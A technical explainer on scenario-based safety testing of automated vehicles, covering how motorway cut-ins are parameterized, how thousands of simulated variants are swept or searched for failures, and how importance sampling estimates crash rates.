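A logical scenario has up to four components, which *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* sets out in mathematical form. It has a list of parameters α₁, …, αₙ and a range Vᵢ for each of them. The ranges span a space V₁ × … × Vₙ with one dimension per parameter. Constraints can remove part of that space, and a joint probability distribution can describe how often each remaining combination occurs in traffic. For the motorway cut-in, the components could be:

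| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Ego speed, speed of the other car, gap when the lane change ends |
| Ranges | 20 to 35 m/s, 15 to 30 m/s, 5 to 40 m |
| Constraint | The other car is slower than the ego vehicle |
| Joint distribution | An estimate from recorded cut-ins |

The base cut-in is the point (30, 20, 25) in this space. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) also allows discrete parameters, which could include the type of the other vehicle.

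A point in this space is a list of numbers, and a rule has to turn it into a scenario. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* therefore defines a logical scenario as a map from the parameter space to concrete scenarios. The map contains every assumption about details that the parameters leave open, for example that the other car changes lanes in 2 s and then holds its speed. These assumptions are easy to overlook because the specification gives no range for them.

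Many researchers do not use a realistic distribution. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a logical scenario by its parameters and ranges alone. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) reviewed one group of 45 studies in which only nine used realistic distributions and the others treated all values as equally likely. Tests without a realistic distribution are good enough for finding failures, but the share of runs that fail does not show how often the system would fail on the road.

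### What a missing parameter can hide

In the base cut-in, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 15.8 m if the other car holds its speed. Suppose instead that the other car starts to brake at deceleration a as soon as it has merged, perhaps because of a queue ahead. While the ego vehicle is reacting, the gap shrinks by vt + ½at² and the closing speed rises to v + at. Once the ego vehicle brakes too, the closing speed falls at a rate of only b − a, because both cars are slowing down. So

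gap needed = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2(b − a))

This holds if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the other car and their speeds match before the other car stops. With v = 10 m/s, t = 0.75 s, b = 6 m/s² and a = 3 m/s², the required gap is 7.50 + 0.84 + 25.01 ≈ 33.4 m, more than twice the previous gap.

| Deceleration of the other car | Gap needed | Result with a gap of 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 15.8 m | Pass, with 9.2 m to spare |
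| 1 m/s² | 19.3 m | Pass, with 5.7 m to spare |
| 2 m/s² | 24.6 m | Pass, with 0.4 m to spare |
| 3 m/s² | 33.4 m | Collision at a closing speed of 7.1 m/s |

A batch that varies only the two speeds and the gap cannot reveal this collision, however many runs it includes. It would record the 25 m case as a comfortable pass.

*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) describes a cut-in by only two numbers, the gap and the speed difference at the moment of the cut-in, and assumes that the other car then keeps a constant speed. According to the paper, most existing studies use a similar simplification.

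Parameterization can also lose a scenario's timing. Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data*, rebuilt recorded cut-ins in two ways. The first version described the cutting-in car's motion only at the start and end of the scenario. The second added the car's speed, distance and timing at the start and end of the lane change. In one cut-in, the added points reduced the typical error in the car's position along the road from 4.95 m to 0.82 m. In another, with a longer lane change, the error fell only from 5.72 m to 3.92 m. The sideways error in the first cut-in was about 0.15 m in both versions, so the two paths look alike on a map even though the car reaches each point at a different time. An error of 5 m is more than half the safety margin in the base cut-in.

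### Setting ranges from traffic data

Parameter ranges usually come from recorded traffic. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) uses driving data to limit its cut-ins to gaps of up to 90 m and relative speeds between 20 m/s closing and 10 m/s separating. For turns, *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) uses more than 2 million recorded cases to show what sideways accelerations occur at different speeds.

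Even a large data set can lack events that safety tests need to cover. The highD data set contains the movements of more than 100,000 cars and trucks, filmed by drones at six places on German motorways. UN Regulation 157 includes a test in which the car ahead brakes to a standstill, but *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) reports that this never happens in highD. A parameter range taken only from these recordings would leave out that test.

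Traffic will sometimes exceed the recorded range. If cut-ins are independent and conditions do not change, the chance that the next one has a smaller gap than all n recorded ones is 1/(n + 1). With 2,916 recordings, that is about 0.03%, so a fleet that encounters a million cut-ins should expect about 340 with a smaller gap than any in the data. Engineers therefore need to extend parameter ranges beyond the data, using crash reports, regulations and the physical limits of vehicles.

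### Why independent sampling produces unrealistic traffic

Suppose half of all recorded cut-ins have a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, and the other half have a gap of 60 m and a closing speed of 15 m/s. Drivers leave more room when the speed difference is large. By the formula for a car that holds its speed, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 1.8 m in the slow case and 30 m in the fast one, so it passes every recorded cut-in.

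If a program instead draws the gap and the closing speed independently, each value still occurs half the time, as in the data, but a quarter of the runs combine a gap of 10 m with a closing speed of 15 m/s. The ego vehicle crashes in all of those runs. The estimated failure rate rises from 0% to 25% because of a combination that no driver in the data produced.

Independent sampling can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of drivers cut in close and the same 10% brake after merging. Then 10% of real cut-ins have both features, but independent draws produce both in only 1% of runs.

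The remedy is to estimate how the parameters vary together. With two parameters and plenty of data this is fairly easy. For example, *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) estimated the joint distribution of gap and speed difference from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. With more parameters, engineers can use a copula, a function that separates each parameter's own distribution from the dependence between them:

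p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p₁(x₁) × … × pₙ(xₙ) × c(u₁, …, uₙ)

Here uᵢ is the probability that parameter i takes a value of at most xᵢ. The factor c is 1 everywhere if the parameters are independent. In the example above, the corresponding factor would be 2 for the two real combinations and 0 for the two invented ones.

*Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on about 18 million events from Mercedes-Benz customers' cars. The events matched two scenarios based on UN Regulation 157, both with a braking car ahead. In one, the time gap to that car tended to be shorter at higher speeds. A simple Gaussian copula, which can represent only one overall trend, made high speeds with long time gaps too common. In the other scenario, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, its samples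 were about seven times as far from the real data as those of two more flexible models.

The cars sent data only when their assistance systems detected a critical situation. The fitted distributions therefore describe critical events. To estimate the risk per mile, an engineer would also need to know how often such events occur.

### Impossible and unlikely combinations

Choosing each parameter's range separately usually allows some combinations that make no sense. If a program draws both speeds in the example uniformly from their ranges, the other car is at least as fast as the ego vehicle in 22% of cases, and no conflict arises. Other combinations are physically impossible. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after 6.7 s, so it cannot brake for 8 s.

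If a scenario needs the other car to be slower than the vehicle under test, a constraint can exclude combinations of speeds where it isn't. However, *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* notes that OpenSCENARIO XML never standardised constraints between parameters, so the program that chooses the values has to apply them. It is often neater to change the parameters. If the engineer specifies the closing speed instead of the other car's speed, and allows only positive values, the other car is always slower.

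Unlikely parameter combinations should stay in the space, but with a low probability. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* warns that removing them in advance can discard rare but critical scenarios. Cut-ins in which no driver could avoid a collision should also stay, since a reference driver can identify them afterwards.

### How simplification changed the verdict in UN Regulation 157

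A parameterized scenario is a useful test only if it leads to the same verdict as the traffic it represents. De Gelder and Op den Camp checked this for the three types of scenario in UN Regulation 157: cut-ins; cut-outs, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and exposes another vehicle in front of it; and lead-vehicle decelerations, in which the car ahead brakes.

They searched the highD data for all three types and kept the more demanding cases:

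- 362 of 2,992 cut-ins, in which the other car was more than 5% slower than the ego vehicle and less than 2 s ahead
- 819 of 3,069 cut-outs, in which the newly exposed vehicle was slower
- 482 of 20,351 decelerations, in which the car ahead braked harder than 2 m/s²

None of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision, so the researchers ran each one at ten initial time gaps, from 2 s down to 0.2 s (60 m to 6 m at 30 m/s). They used four driver models (the regulation's cut-in rule, its competent and careful driver, a model based on RSS, and the Fuzzy Safety Model) and judged every run by collisions, TTC and brake threat number. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision when the other vehicles moved as recorded.

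| Driver model | Cut-in (3,620 runs) | Cut-out (8,190 runs) | Lead-vehicle deceleration (4,820 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in rule | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Competent and careful driver | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 387 | 23 | 15 |

The first two models crashed so often behind a braking car because they do not account for its deceleration and brake too late. The researchers shortened the time gaps on purpose, so the counts are not estimates of crash rates.

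They then replaced each recording with a parameterized version and compared the verdicts. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded scenarios that the parameterized versions reproduce. Precision is the share of failures in the parameterized versions that also occur in the recorded ones. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Suppose 100 recorded scenarios and 120 parameterized ones fail, and 90 scenarios fail in both forms. Recall is then 90%, precision is 75% and F1 is 0.82. An F1 of 1 means that the simplification never changed a verdict.

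Some versions used physical parameters, such as speed and deceleration. Others used a form of dimension reduction developed in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022). That paper describes each cut-in with 103 numbers: the other car's speed and sideways position at 50 moments, the duration, the ego vehicle's initial speed and the initial distance. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the pattern in which the recorded cut-ins differ most from their average, then the pattern that explains most of the remaining differences, and so on. The average plus a weighted sum of the first few patterns approximates each cut-in, and the weights become the new parameters.

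**Cut-ins.** The version modelled on the regulation has three parameters: the initial speeds of both cars and the sideways speed of the car that cuts in. It assumes that this car's forward speed stays constant. Adding the car's average acceleration improved the F1 score. Removing its sideways speed, so that it changed lanes instantly, generally made the score much worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and failed tests that it would have passed against the recorded car. The exception was the regulation's cut-in rule, judged by TTC or brake threat number, which is so sensitive to the other car's acceleration that the two versions with acceleration worked best, even when the lane change was instant. In most other comparisons, SVD with four or five parameters scored highest.

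For cut-outs, no version worked well with every model. With the cut-in rule and the competent and careful driver, only the two versions that included the average accelerations of both other vehicles avoided low scores. SVD distorted the accelerations slightly, and even small changes in acceleration could reverse the result. With RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model, the version with constant speeds and an instant lane change missed so many failures that its F1 score was almost zero. SVD with three or five parameters also scored poorly. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model rarely crashed, so a few wrong results had a large effect on the scores.

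For lead-vehicle decelerations, the version based on the regulation used the initial speed, final speed and average deceleration, and assumed that speed falls linearly. Another version used a smooth curve instead. Both missed many failures. A likely reason is that an average hides hard braking. Braking at 1 m/s² for 2 s and then at 5 m/s² for 2 s gives the same average as braking steadily at 3 m/s². SVD performed much better, and its five-parameter version had the best score in every comparison.

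Every version achieved a perfect score for decelerations with the cut-in rule when the criterion was TTC or brake threat number. These scores are of little use to an engineer, because that model failed 4,819 of the 4,820 recorded cases and almost any simplification would have agreed with it.

The recorded scenarios were simulations, with time gaps that the original drivers had not chosen. The comparison therefore measures only the error that parameterization adds. Even so, it shows that the best parameters depend on the type of scenario, the driving system and the criterion. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require applicants to justify their choice of parameters for all three. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a later amendment, *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), covers terminology and lane changes but includes no such requirement.

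### How many parameters to use

More parameters preserve more of the original traffic. In the 2022 paper, two SVD parameters captured 63% of the variation between cut-ins, three captured 85% and four captured 94%. But these percentages do not measure the effect on the test. For example, a moment of hard braking may contribute little to the total variation yet cause a crash.

Each added parameter multiplies the number of possible tests. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) describes a pedestrian or cyclist crossing with five parameters: the speeds of both road users, the angle of approach, the initial distance and the time of appearance. With five to nine values for each, there are 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations. A sixth parameter with ten values would raise that to 151,200.

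The data also become too sparse to support a reliable distribution. Dividing each of four parameters into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells, and 2,916 recorded cut-ins leave at least 7,084 of them empty. The statistical method then determines the probability assigned to the empty cells.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025), in *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, show how much the choice of distribution can matter. They fitted two kinds of distribution to 2,916 highD cut-ins, each described by four parameters, and simulated the Fuzzy Safety Model with each distribution. Kernel density estimation puts a small hill of probability around every recorded case and adds the hills together. A normalizing flow uses a neural network to reshape a simple bell-shaped distribution until it fits the data. On average, the estimated collision probability was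 about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation.

Overall, the flow fitted held-out cut-ins better than kernel density estimation did. Near the extremes, where collisions happen, the two methods performed about equally well once they had more than 40% of the data. Kernel density estimation may put too much probability at the extremes, but the researchers could not determine which estimate was closer because they did not know the true collision rate. A developer who reports only one estimate leaves out the largest uncertainty in the result.

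When data are scarce, treating parameters as independent sometimes works better than modeling their dependence. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues compared generated scenarios with recordings they had set aside, using a distance measure on which lower is better. Treating the SVD parameters as independent worsened the result from 0.84 to 0.99 for decelerations, which had 1,150 recordings, but improved it slightly, from 1.30 to 1.28, for cut-ins, which had only 289. Assuming independence does less harm with SVD parameters than with physical parameters such as gap and speed, because SVD has already removed the linear correlations.

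A practical drawback of SVD parameters is that they have no physical meaning. In the model for decelerations, raising the first parameter by one unit shortens the scenario by 1.5 s, lowers the initial speed by 15 km/h and lengthens the time gap by 0.28 s. An engineer who wants a time gap of exactly 1 s has to find combinations of parameters that produce it. It is also hard to discuss with a regulator whether a range for such a parameter is reasonable. Generative neural networks have the same problem, since their internal variables are also learned parameters. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that developers still need to check whether those parameters are suitable.

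For these reasons, a simpler set of parameters can be the better choice even with a lower F1 score. Recall matters most for safety, because a missed failure can hide a dangerous weakness. But a set that produces many false failures may lead engineers to make a safe system needlessly cautious.

De Gelder and Op den Camp also see value in running unparameterized recordings alongside the variants, despite the limits of replay. The recordings show whether the parameters still suit the current software. When the fleet records new cut-ins, the developer can run each one both as recorded and in parameterized form. If the software fails the recorded version but passes the parameterized one, engineers should look for what the parameters left out, such as a car braking just after merging.

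## Sweeping thousands of variants: finding failures and estimating how often they occur

After choosing a scenario's parameters, engineers decide which combinations of values to run. A sweep is a batch of runs that covers many combinations. For the motorway cut-in, a simple sweep could use 36 gaps from 5 to 40 m, 20 closing speeds from 1 to 20 m/s, and reaction times of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 s. Covering every combination takes 36 × 20 × 4 = 2,880 runs. Engineers cannot set the reaction time of a real ADS directly, but they can delay its sensor data by fixed amounts.

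If the other car holds its speed and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², the base formula predicts all 2,880 results. A run fails if the gap is no larger than vt + v²/12.

| Reaction time | Gap needed at 5 m/s | At 10 m/s | At 15 m/s | At 20 m/s | Failures in 720 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.6 m | 13.3 m | 26.3 m | 43.3 m | 264 |
| 0.75 s | 5.8 m | 15.8 m | 30.0 m | 48.3 m | 303 |
| 1 s | 7.1 m | 18.3 m | 33.8 m | 53.3 m | 342 |
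| 1.25 s | 8.3 m | 20.8 m | 37.5 m | 58.3 m | 371 |

When the gap is plotted against closing speed, a curve separates the runs that pass, above it, from those that fail, below it. The curve starts near the bottom left corner of the chart and steepens as speed increases, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. For a reaction time of 0.75 s, the curve leaves the top of the chart just below 18 m/s, so every run at a higher closing speed fails. Each extra 0.25 s of reaction time raises the curve by 2.5 m at 10 m/s and by 5 m at 20 m/s.

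Of all the runs, 1,280 (44%) fail. This percentage depends on the chosen ranges as much as on the vehicle. Adding gaps from 41 to 76 m would lower it to 24% without any change to the software. The position of the boundary between passes and failures is more informative, and so are departures from it. In a full simulation, a failure far above the boundary suggests that the software recognised the other car late. A pass far below it may mean that the ego vehicle swerved or that the test is faulty.

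Large grids quickly become too expensive, since six parameters with ten values each already make a million runs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 simulations of a commercial self-driving truck, run in 26 hours on a cloud machine that costs $1.20 an hour, or about 47 s and 1.6 cents per run. At that rate, the 2,880-run sweep takes 38 hours and costs $45, while a million runs take 18 months and cost about $16,000. Using more machines would shorten the time without lowering the total cost.

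### Choosing all the runs in advance

A grid is easy to explain and repeat, and it shows the shape of the boundary. But it never tests the values between its steps. If a software fault appears only at gaps between 12.2 and 12.8 m, a grid with steps of 1 m will not find it. A grid also wastes runs on parameters that don't matter. If one of the six parameters has no effect, the million runs contain only 100,000 different tests.

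Random sampling draws a new value for every parameter in every run, so a thousand runs try about a thousand different gaps. Engineers can stop or extend the batch at any time. For a given number of runs, the chance of finding a failure depends only on how much of the space the failures occupy, not on the number of parameters. If they occupy 0.1% of it, the probability that 2,880 random runs miss them all is 0.999²⁸⁸⁰, or about 6%. But random points form clusters and leave holes.

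Latin hypercube sampling spreads the points more evenly. For ten runs of the cut-in, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each parameter into ten equally probable slices. If all gaps are equally likely, each slice of the gap is 3.5 m wide.
2. Draw one value from every slice.
3. Shuffle each parameter's ten values separately, then combine the first value of every list into the first run, the second values into the second run, and so on.

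Every slice of every parameter then occurs exactly once, but some combinations may be missing. For example, the shortest gaps may never occur together with the highest closing speeds. Shuffling the parameters separately also treats them as independent, which can produce the unrealistic traffic described in the previous section unless the engineer corrects for it.

Combinatorial testing guarantees coverage of every combination of values, but only within small groups of parameters. It relies on few software failures needing many conditions at once. According to *Autonomous Systems*, a web page from the US standards institute NIST, nearly all failures involve at most six factors. The page gives the example of a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

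The method uses a covering array, a list of tests in which every combination of values of any t parameters occurs at least once. The number t is the strength of the array. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and if each parameter has ten values, each pair has 100 combinations. A single run covers one combination from each pair, so an array of strength two needs at least 100 runs. Strength three needs at least 1,000, still far fewer than the million needed to test every combination of all six parameters. Real arrays are somewhat larger than this minimum. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes that finding the smallest array is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently for large problems, so tools generate a reasonably small one instead.

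NIST argues that if all failures involved at most t factors, testing every t-way combination would in a sense be equivalent to exhaustive testing. That assumption is optimistic for driving software. The array covers only the listed values, so a continuous quantity such as the gap has the same problem as in a grid. An array of strength two also contains any particular four-way combination only by chance. *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing* (Klück, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that the evidence on strength comes from systems such as servers and databases, and that the strength needed for driving functions is still unknown. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) sensibly proposes using covering arrays for discrete choices, such as the type of vehicle, and a search for continuous parameters.

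### Concentrating runs near the boundary

The engineer learns little from most of the 2,880 runs, because they lie far from the boundary and their results are predictable. A program that uses earlier results to choose the next run can avoid the uninformative ones.

The program can trace the boundary between passes and failures without running every variant if a longer gap never makes the outcome worse and a higher closing speed never makes it better. It starts at the smallest gap and the lowest closing speed. After a pass it raises the closing speed by one step, and after a failure it widens the gap by one step. Each result determines the remaining outcomes in one row or column of the grid. For example, if the ego vehicle passes with a gap of 5 m, it would also pass with every longer gap at that speed. The search takes at most 36 + 20 − 1 = 55 runs for each reaction time, or 220 in total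 instead of 2,880.

The method fails when the assumption is wrong. A planner that brakes when the gap is long and swerves when it is short may pass at 12 m, fail at 14 m and pass again at 18 m. The program could miss an isolated range of failures like this, so engineers should add some random runs away from the boundary. Flaky tests are another problem because one wrong result can misdirect all the later steps, so each variant near the boundary needs several runs.

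*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) applies the idea to a single parameter, the width of the gap between two cars parked on opposite sides of the road. The ego vehicle has to drive between them. Neither car blocks the lane at first, but the researchers narrow the gap step by step and repeat the test at each width to find where the driving system refuses to go through. They estimate the uncertainty in that width with a bootstrap, which recalculates the result from many random resamples of the runs. Comparing results across widths can reveal a change in behaviour that a collision count would miss, since a car that stops too early does not crash.

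### Searching for the lowest safety score

A search algorithm looks for failures by minimising a safety score, such as the smallest gap or the lowest TTC. The score has to fall as runs get closer to failure. If a parameter change reduces the smallest gap from 9 m to 6 m, the algorithm can use that drop to identify the more dangerous direction, even though both runs passed.

Evolutionary algorithms, also called genetic algorithms, do this by selecting and recombining variants. Klück and colleagues used the following steps to test emergency braking:

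1. Run 40 random variants and record the lowest TTC in each.
2. Pick three variants at random and keep the most dangerous one. Repeat this until there are enough for the next generation.
3. Swap some parameter values between pairs of the selected variants.
4. Replace a few values with new random ones, so that the search can reach other parts of the space.
5. Run the new variants and go back to step 2. They stopped after five generations.

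In the cut-in, swapping parameter values could combine the short gap of one variant with the high closing speed of another. The method is simple, handles most kinds of parameters, and can run a whole generation in parallel. Its main weakness is that it may keep returning to the first dangerous region it finds.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are too slow for thousands of runs. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) starts with a small set of runs and fits a Gaussian process to their scores. This statistical model predicts the score of every untested variant and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The program then runs the most promising variant, updates the model and repeats.

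One way to choose the next variant is to subtract twice the uncertainty from each prediction and take the lowest result. Suppose the model predicts a smallest gap of 3 ± 0.5 m for one variant and 5 ± 3 m for another. The results are 2 m and −1 m, so the program runs the second variant, whose prediction is too uncertain to rule out a crash. The method becomes less reliable with many parameters, or when the score jumps, for instance because the planner switches from braking to swerving.

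In adaptive stress testing (AST), a learning program changes the situation during the run. Warner and colleagues used it on a scenario in which a car cuts in front of the truck on a motorway. At every time step, the program added an error to where the truck's software perceived the other car to be. The standard deviation of the error along the road was 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 1.5 m at 25 m.

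The program used reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards, to learn which errors to add. At each step, its reward was the logarithm of the error's probability, so unlikely errors lowered its score more. If the run ended without a collision, it also received a large penalty that grew with the smallest distance between the vehicles. The best score therefore comes from the most probable sequence of errors that causes a crash.

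### How the search methods compare

Warner and colleagues compared AST with random errors and with diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS). DiFS trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used in many image generators, to produce sequences of errors. It repeatedly keeps the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrains the model on them.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
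|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The figures exclude 1,000 training runs for each learning method, which took 9 hours for AST and 13 hours for DiFS. Random sampling needed no training, but it found no failures in 26 hours.

AST's collisions were mostly variations on one pattern, a problem known as mode collapse, although AST looks far better in the table. DiFS found a more varied set, and its error sequences were much more probable under the assumed error model. Even the DiFS collisions need checking before they are attributed to the planner. The researchers classed four of the nine as physically impossible to avoid by braking and five as planner failures.

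Klück and colleagues show what a search can miss. They tested two prototype emergency braking systems in scenes with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. They ran ten batches of random tests, ten batches of genetic search, and two covering arrays, one of strength two and one of strength three.

| Method | Tests per batch | Failures, system 1 | Failures, system 2 | Front collisions with second pedestrian, system 2 |
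|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of ten batches) | 978 | 39 | 34 | 0 in all batches |
| Genetic search (average of ten batches) | About 970 | 198 | 397 | 0 in all batches |
| All pairs | 978 | 36 | 77 | 1 |
| All triples | 21,418 | 1,851 | 1,898 | 286 |

Genetic search found five to twelve times as many failures as random testing, but in ten batches it never produced a front collision between the second system and the second pedestrian, who crossed from the far side of the road. Klück and colleagues attribute a similar pattern in the first system to the search concentrating on regions where failures are easy to find. The array of triples did produce such collisions. It was more than twice as large as all ten genetic batches together, but its size doesn't fully explain the difference. If these collisions had been as common in the random tests as in the array, the 9,780 random tests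 would have contained about 130.

A test on a larger driving system also favours guided search. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, behind a braking car. Four parameters gave 60,480 variants, and each method was limited to 11,000 tests. The best method was a form of simulated annealing, which moves from variant to variant and sometimes accepts a safer one to avoid getting stuck. Zhou reports that it covered 97% of the known crash variants, compared with 77% for a genetic algorithm and 25% for random testing.

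The known crashes include only those that at least one of the compared methods found. The published percentages imply more harmless variants than the methods could have run in total, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures. With only four parameters, running the entire grid would have taken just five and a half times one method's budget.

How researchers count failures matters as much as which search algorithm they use. In *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), the new method and the older AV-Fuzzer took about the same number of steps to find their first collision and found similar numbers of collisions overall, but the new method exposed 11 types of collision on average, compared with five for AV-Fuzzer. *Dynasto* (2026) counts only failures that are both valid and distinct, because a search rewarded for any crash may learn to ram the ego vehicle. Evolutionary search still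 clearly outperformed random search under this stricter count, with a budget of 4,000 runs.

No search algorithm is best for every system, and in *DreamTest* (2026) the best one changed from task to task. *DreamTest* uses a world model to select 50 variants to run in the real simulator. On a parking task, the best search with this model found 10.2 new failures on average, compared with 5.4 for the strongest alternative model. The gap was smaller on a small simulated racing car, at 7.7 to 6.3.

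### Why a search cannot measure risk

AST caused a collision in 94.6% of its test runs. This percentage measures how well the program had learned to cause crashes, not how often the truck would crash in cut-ins. If Warner and colleagues had trained AST for longer, the percentage might have risen without any change in the truck's safety.

Most methods in the literature have the same limitation because they were built to find failures. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 32 works, which usually aimed to find the first failure, the worst one or as many as possible. Only a few tried to estimate a failure rate.

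A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that methods targeting individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space.

The simplest way to estimate how often a system fails is to draw the variants at random from the distribution of real traffic. If k of n runs fail, the estimated failure probability is k/n. Let p be the true probability. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a small p is almost exactly √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

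e = √(p/n) / p = 1/√(pn), so n = 1/(pe²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes n = 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.1²) = 100 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 failures, which is about the number needed to reach this accuracy for any rare event. At 47 s and 1.6 cents per run, the runs would take one machine 150 years and cost $1.6 million. All of them would have to be repeated for each new version of the software.

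None of the 2,000 random truck runs ended in a collision, so by the 3/n rule the collision probability was below 0.15% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that one scenario and the assumed sensor errors.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of variant x in real traffic, and q(x) its probability in the simulation, called the proposal distribution. I(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. The estimated failure probability is

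p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the run. If the simulation samples a variant 1,000 times as often as it occurs in traffic, a failure in that variant counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is severe, that the ego vehicle crashes in 1% of severe cut-ins, and that it never crashes in ordinary ones. The true crash probability is one in a million. The engineer runs 20,000 simulations and makes half of them severe. About 100 of these 10,000 severe runs end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

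100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

This weighted estimate is correct. With 100 crashes, its relative error is again about 10%, but it took 20,000 runs instead of 100 million. The unweighted share of crashes, 0.5%, is 5,000 times too high.

The method gives the right answer on average only if the proposal can produce every kind of failure, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally. In practice, the proposal must also produce each kind often enough.

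Suppose the ego vehicle has a second weakness unknown to the engineer. One cut-in in 100,000 involves a trailer that the software fails to recognise, and half of these end in a crash even though the cut-in is otherwise ordinary. This raises the true rate from one to six crashes per million cut-ins. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 5% chance of containing such a crash. In the other 95% of cases, the engineer still reports one crash per million, with a relative error of 10%.

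If the crash does turn up, the estimate is too high instead. The crash has a weight of about 2, because ordinary cut-ins are half as common under the proposal as in traffic, so it alone adds 2/20,000, or 100 per million, to the estimate. The method is still correct when averaged over many repetitions of the whole sweep, but any one sweep can be badly wrong, and its calculated error does not reflect the second weakness until the sweep finds it.

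*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) illustrates a related problem, in which a poor proposal draws many of its samples from the improbable space between two separate failure regions. Engineers can reduce the danger by using several search methods to look for different kinds of failure before choosing a proposal, and by including some ordinary traffic in it. They should also report the largest weights, because the estimate is unreliable if one or two runs account for most of the sum.

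### Crash rates from adversarial traffic

The formula is harder to apply to a whole drive, because the drive's weight is the product of the weights of all the changed decisions. If the simulation makes each of 100 decisions twice as likely as in real traffic, the drive's weight is 1/2¹⁰⁰, and estimates that depend on such weights are useless in practice.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) addresses this by changing very few of the surrounding cars' decisions. These cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability that a neural network has learned. Hardly any moments in a drive are dangerous enough to teach the network anything, so the researchers removed the others from the training data. In one experiment, they removed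 99.3% of all time steps.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the vehicle under test crashed in 0.32% of the adversarial runs, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary simulated traffic (1.58 crashes per 10 million runs). After weighting, the adversarial result agreed with the ordinary rate. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The formula for n also gives 190 million if the 30% margin is a 90% confidence interval.

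The experiments also produced a misleading proposal. When the network learned from traffic it was itself controlling, the finished traffic model underestimated the vehicle's true crash rate, even though a steady rise in crashes during training had suggested progress. Training on a separate, fixed source of data solved the problem. The researchers could detect the error because they had also run 234 million ordinary simulations. At the truck simulation's 47 s per run, that check would take one machine 350 years, so a developer with a slow simulator has to validate the method on something faster.

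*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned the approach into an open-source traffic simulator. Each dangerous behaviour has a trigger condition, an action and a probability. For example, a rear-end collision might become possible when a driver is within 20 m of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower.

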